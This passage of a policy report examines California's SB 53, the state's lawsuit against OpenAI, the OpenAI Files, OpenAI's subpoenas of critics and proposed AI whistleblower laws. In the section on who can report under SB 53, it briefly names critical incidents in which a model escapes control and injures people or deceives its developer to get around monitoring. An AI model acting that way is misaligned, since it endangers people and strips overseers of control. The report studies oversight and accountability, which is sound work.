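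Bonta announced a formal investigation of the incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in mid-November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

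The state's summary of the lawsuit mentions neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex, so the case may never settle what the clause meant. But the lawsuit's accusations, so far unproven, give Johnston an example he lacked in 2024, when he suggested that companies might face deception claims over their safety practices.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI has rewritten the clause. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of the framework and had paused its largest planned run of one kind of training. By then OpenAI had also said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical cyber threshold, and had paused some internal work on the model until it could strengthen security. Pausing that work was a sacrifice and a step toward what its framework required, although it came after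 a public disaster.

### How low the floor is

Johnston told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company only has to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it", and can change the plan as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

Johnston left out some of the law's provisions. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. The law also protects some whistleblowers. But Johnston is right about the plan itself. A company has to define thresholds but can set them very high, and it has to describe its approach to outside assessment but doesn't have to commission any particular assessment.

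Even a weak legal minimum would have mattered when xAI broke its own limit on dishonesty. A large developer that did the same today could face a penalty, but it could avoid one by raising the limit before the release and publishing a reason within 30 days. Because the law penalizes broken promises but not weak ones, it gives companies a reason to promise less. Johnston, a former Humane League campaigner, had described food companies responding to liability in the same way.

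Anthropic, for example, published a Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect, and kept its RSP as a separate voluntary policy. Gallagher calls the FCF significantly thinner than the RSP. She writes that it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed commitments stay in the RSP, which the law doesn't require Anthropic to follow.

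Anthropic explained the split when it published the FCF, saying the RSP would reflect what it thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond or differed from legal requirements. There is a good argument for this, since a company that risks a fine for missing an ambitious goal may stop setting ambitious goals, and a separate voluntary policy lets it keep them. The law still partly covers the RSP. Anthropic can drop a promise in it, but can't make false statements, there or elsewhere, about how it manages catastrophic risk.

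In the same post, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve and competition grows. This wording covers only quiet abandonment. About two months later, Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to pause. Even if the pledge had been in the FCF, SB 53 would have allowed this as long as Anthropic published a justification.

### Who should write the rules

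Gallagher identifies three gaps in laws like SB 53. The minimum standards for a framework are weak or missing, no independent party verifies that a company followed its framework, and nothing stops the company from weakening it. She also thinks the penalty is too small to deter anyone, comparing the $1 million maximum with OpenAI's valuation at the time, $730 billion.

Most proposals for reform focus on independent auditing. Gallagher supports it but argues that it isn't enough, because an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed the FCF would probably find that it had. In her view, the FCF was designed to be easy to pass, so auditors need a standard that the company did not write.

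Gallagher's model is financial accounting. In the United States, a nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board. Companies hire auditors to check their books against those rules. Gallagher also points to a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Under their plan, the government would decide what outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

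Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser on AI, has defended the flexibility of SB 53. Gallagher reports his view that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. She concedes he is probably right that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but she doesn't think this means companies should write their own.

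Ball's objection is strongest against detailed minimum standards. Accountants largely agree on what they are measuring, but AI developers still disagree about which tests show that a model is dangerous. Anthropic said its own thresholds had proved ambiguous, and a statute that wrote them into law in 2023 might have worked no better. An expert body could revise its standards faster than a legislature could, but it would still need to know what the standards should require.

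His objection has much less force against independent verification. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, someone outside OpenAI needed to read the table and its appendix before the release and decide whether the company had to show that the model lacked autonomy, which required no new theory of AI risk. An auditor could also have looked at the results of the extra tests that Google claimed to have run on Deep Think. A barrier to weakening commitments is harder to design, because companies that know they can't easily take back a promise will promise less unless the law also sets a minimum.

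OpenAI now thinks California can set some of that minimum. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company had lobbied against SB 53 but in August asked the state to require monitoring and stronger security while developers train and test their models. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals. That risk is limited while the law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would grow if California lowered the threshold.

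### Other states and Washington

New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, so it shares SB 53's main weakness. Congress could preempt both laws, overriding them with federal law, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In March 2026 the White House recommended preempting state AI laws. According to Gallagher, it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks, verification or minimum standards in their place.

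Anthropic also wants a federal law, but one based on transparency. In 2025 it proposed requiring the largest developers to publish a framework and system cards, and making it illegal to lie about compliance. The proposal doesn't prescribe particular technical methods, so it would probably extend much the same low minimum standard to the whole country.

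## The OpenAI Files, the subpoenas and protection for whistleblowers

The Midas Project caught xAI exceeding its own limit on dishonesty because xAI had published both the limit and the score. But when Google said it had run extra safety tests on Deep Think, only its employees could tell whether it had. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones who know enough to identify its risks. How much Johnston can find out therefore depends partly on whether those people are free to talk.

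### The OpenAI Files

On 18 June 2025, The Midas Project and another nonprofit, the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a 50-page report on how OpenAI had changed since its founding. It covers transparency and safety, conflicts of interest, Sam Altman's integrity, and the company's planned restructuring. The report draws on more than 200 sources, including accounts from dozens of former employees, according to the Tech Oversight Project's launch statement, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, notes that much of the material had already appeared in the press.

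Johnston described the report as "an archival project" that showed readers what OpenAI was like then and now and let them draw their own conclusions, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*. His partners at the Tech Oversight Project were less restrained, and in the launch statement their director, Sacha Haworth, accused Altman of repeatedly lying to board members and of self-dealing. Readers have reason to wonder what such hostile compilers left out, but they can at least look up the public sources themselves.

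One of the changed promises was to cap investors' profits at 100 times what they put in. OpenAI had set the cap so that if it built AI able to do all human work, the proceeds would go to humanity. It now planned to remove the cap. Johnston argued that OpenAI's nonprofit structure gave it a legal duty to everyone, and that the restructuring might deprive each person of "a slice of the future".

The launch statement also warned that control could pass from the nonprofit's board to a company with duties to shareholders. This warning was partly out of date. Nolan reports that in May OpenAI had scrapped its plan to spin off the business, and now proposed to turn it into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would control. The new plan would still remove the profit cap.

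OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge and did not respond to Nolan. The two nonprofits said they had received no funding or help from Elon Musk, xAI, Anthropic or any other competitor of OpenAI.

### What departing staff had to sign

The launch statement also accuses OpenAI of using restrictive agreements and threats to equity to silence criticism. This practice had come to light a year earlier. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, dates it to 2017 or earlier. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. If they refused, it threatened to take back equity they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars, or to make it unsellable. Those who signed became personally liable, without limit, for any later harm they did to OpenAI's finances or reputation.

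The agreement also barred people who signed it from acknowledging that it existed, as Kelsey Piper of Vox reported when breaking the story in May 2024. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces Piper's account alongside Altman's reply that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Altman apologised for the terms and said he had not known about them. Gizmodo reported that Vox then obtained documents suggesting he had known, since he and other executives had signed papers containing the threat. He may not have read the clause, but his signature makes his explanation harder to accept.

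OpenAI promised not to enforce the terms and to leave them out of future contracts. It gave way to press coverage within weeks, which supports Johnston's argument from reputation. But this concession was easier to make than delaying a model would be, and the pressure could begin only after someone had shown a journalist the secret documents. Bullock and Arnold add that the promise did not change the law, so any other AI company could ask its staff to sign something similar.

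*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, had refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million in equity. In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal.

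### OpenAI subpoenas its critics

On the evening of 19 August 2025, Johnston's roommate texted him that a man was at their door with legal documents. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* describes Johnston as The Midas Project's only employee at the time. The group had produced the OpenAI Files and organised an open letter, with more than 10,000 signatures, asking OpenAI to be transparent about its restructuring.

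The documents were a subpoena, a legal order to hand over records, from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI for straying from its nonprofit mission. Johnston said OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor his group had spoken to, and what the group had told the former employees. NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas.

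Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas. He said that several organisations had opposed the restructuring after Musk sued, and that this raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. In Johnston's case, Kwon's reason was that Johnston had "backed Elon's opposition to OpenAI's restructuring", according to *OpenAI #15*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz. Kwon also published the full subpoena.

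Johnston replied that The Midas Project had "never spoken with or taken funding from Musk and ilk" and would have told OpenAI so if asked. He added that the group had criticised Musk's management of xAI so harshly that OpenAI looked saintly by comparison, Futurism reports.

Kwon's question about funding was legitimate. A reader of Johnston's launch post had raised much the same worry in 2024. But by August 2025 the group had publicly denied receiving any support from Musk. OpenAI did not have to believe the denial, but it could have tested it with a narrow request about money and contacts with Musk. OpenAI's demand for conversations with former employees and congressional offices went much further, and Kwon's explanation doesn't account for it.

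The other subpoenas add to the doubt. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had filed a brief in Musk's case, said a sheriff's deputy served his subpoena during dinner. In it, OpenAI asked for all his private communications about SB 53, a bill Encode was sponsoring. Calvin kept quiet about the subpoena until Governor Newsom had signed the bill, to avoid distracting from it.

Weeks after his exchange with Kwon, Johnston said that insurance brokers were refusing to insure The Midas Project because of the news coverage. He suggested that making an organisation uninsurable was another way to constrain its speech, and that "maybe that's what's happened to us". This is his account of the brokers' motives, and it doesn't show that OpenAI intended the result. It is unclear whether he ever had to hand over the records.

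The subpoena may also have discouraged people who never received one. An OpenAI employee thinking of calling Johnston now knew that the company might demand his records of the call, and that he had no staff and perhaps no insurance to help him resist.

### Why transparency comes first

Johnston discussed the Files and the subpoenas on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*, published on 27 November 2025. According to the institute's summary, he discusses why transparency is crucial while technical solutions to AI safety remain elusive, and how public pressure can influence much larger companies.

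His earlier writing suggests how the two ideas fit together. Campaigners can demand disclosure without knowing which safeguards work, which gets around the gap in his 2024 plan. If a company has to show which tests it ran and what it found, researchers, customers and legislators can argue about whether the testing was enough, and campaigners can embarrass the companies that did least.

Under disclosure rules, a company still describes its own conduct. An auditor could check the description, but lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53. Until a law restores it, employees are the main check. Johnston's argument seems to favour strong protection for whistleblowers, though this is an inference, since he has said little in public about whistleblower law. The inference fits his view in 2024 that talent was one of the real sources of power over an AI company.

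### Who can report what under SB 53

The final terms of SB 53, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), forbid retaliation against "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those incidents include a model escaping control and killing or injuring someone, or deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Covered employees can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

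The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk that meets the act's threshold for casualties or damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

Legislators narrowed these terms before passing the bill. An earlier version also protected contractors, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* records, but the final one doesn't. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments for restricting who qualifies. The word "illusion" is fair for contractors but too strong for the safety staff the law covers.

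Suppose an employee who tests models for dangerous abilities believes that her company skipped a safeguard its framework requires, as The Midas Project alleged in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. She first writes to the Attorney General. SB 53 protects this report, because a large developer that breaks its framework violates the act. She doesn't have to show that anyone could have died, and she keeps the protection even if she is wrong about an ambiguous clause in the framework, as long as her reading is reasonable.

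If she were a product engineer with no safety duties, SB 53's whistleblower protection would not apply. She could probably still rely on an older California law, Labor Code section 1102.5, which protects employees who report violations of any law to the government or inside their company. Because SB 53 made it illegal for a company to break its framework, the older law now covers reports of that too. But if a company removes a promise from its framework, staff can no longer report breaking that promise as a violation, and they have to show a catastrophic danger instead.

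Next she sends the same evidence to The Midas Project, or to an outside evaluator such as METR. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists either group as a recipient, so the company could punish her for this second disclosure. It could also sue her if the documents contain trade secrets. Federal law gives her immunity only if she reveals those in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. Her letter to the Attorney General remains protected, but if the company fires her, it can say it did so because of the second disclosure.

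Disputes over motive are hard for employees to win. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said her objections were unrelated to the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies.

There are good reasons to leave watchdogs off the list. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let companies acquire rivals' secrets by hiring their staff, and that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. The Attorney General can keep such details confidential. But he can also fail to act on a report, and the public would find it hard to tell, which matters because Johnston's kind of pressure can't begin until the public knows something is wrong. California exempts these reports from public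 records requests, and the Attorney General only has to publish anonymised, combined information about them once a year, starting in 2027.

The Midas Project can't fill the gap through California's other reporting channel. Anyone may report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but most qualifying incidents involve actual harm, and skipping a safeguard usually causes none.

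### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law and the danger falls short of SB 53's threshold. It would also protect workers who report security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal an AI company's technology. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists independent contractors among the people the bill would protect.

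Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represented OpenAI whistleblowers, wants the bill passed. Its *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* explains that, under the bill, a worker who suffers retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, after 180 days, take the case to a federal jury. A worker who won could get their job back with double back pay. Companies could not use contracts to make workers give up these rights.

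The bill would add little protection for the employee in the example, because California already protects her report to the Attorney General, but it would help a contractor in her position a great deal. Neither could safely call Johnston, because the bill doesn't protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, as Bullock and Arnold note.

Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues, writing in August, thought this gave the proposal its best chance so far of reaching a vote.

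They support the bill but say it helps only people who have already spoken. It would stop a company from enforcing a silencing agreement against a whistleblower, but not from asking staff to sign one. Employees who don't know that the agreement is unenforceable will obey it. The Securities and Exchange Commission already treats imposing such an agreement as a violation in itself, and one case led to an $18 million penalty. With a similar rule for AI companies, regulators could have acted against OpenAI's exit agreements before anyone risked breaking one.

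Unpaid outside testers would also remain unprotected, even though a company can cut off their access if they find something inconvenient. The bill's wording leaves it unclear whether taking back equity counts as retaliation, and Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to add a sentence saying that it does. This would matter most to people in Kokotajlo's position, who are already giving up their jobs but could still lose their equity.
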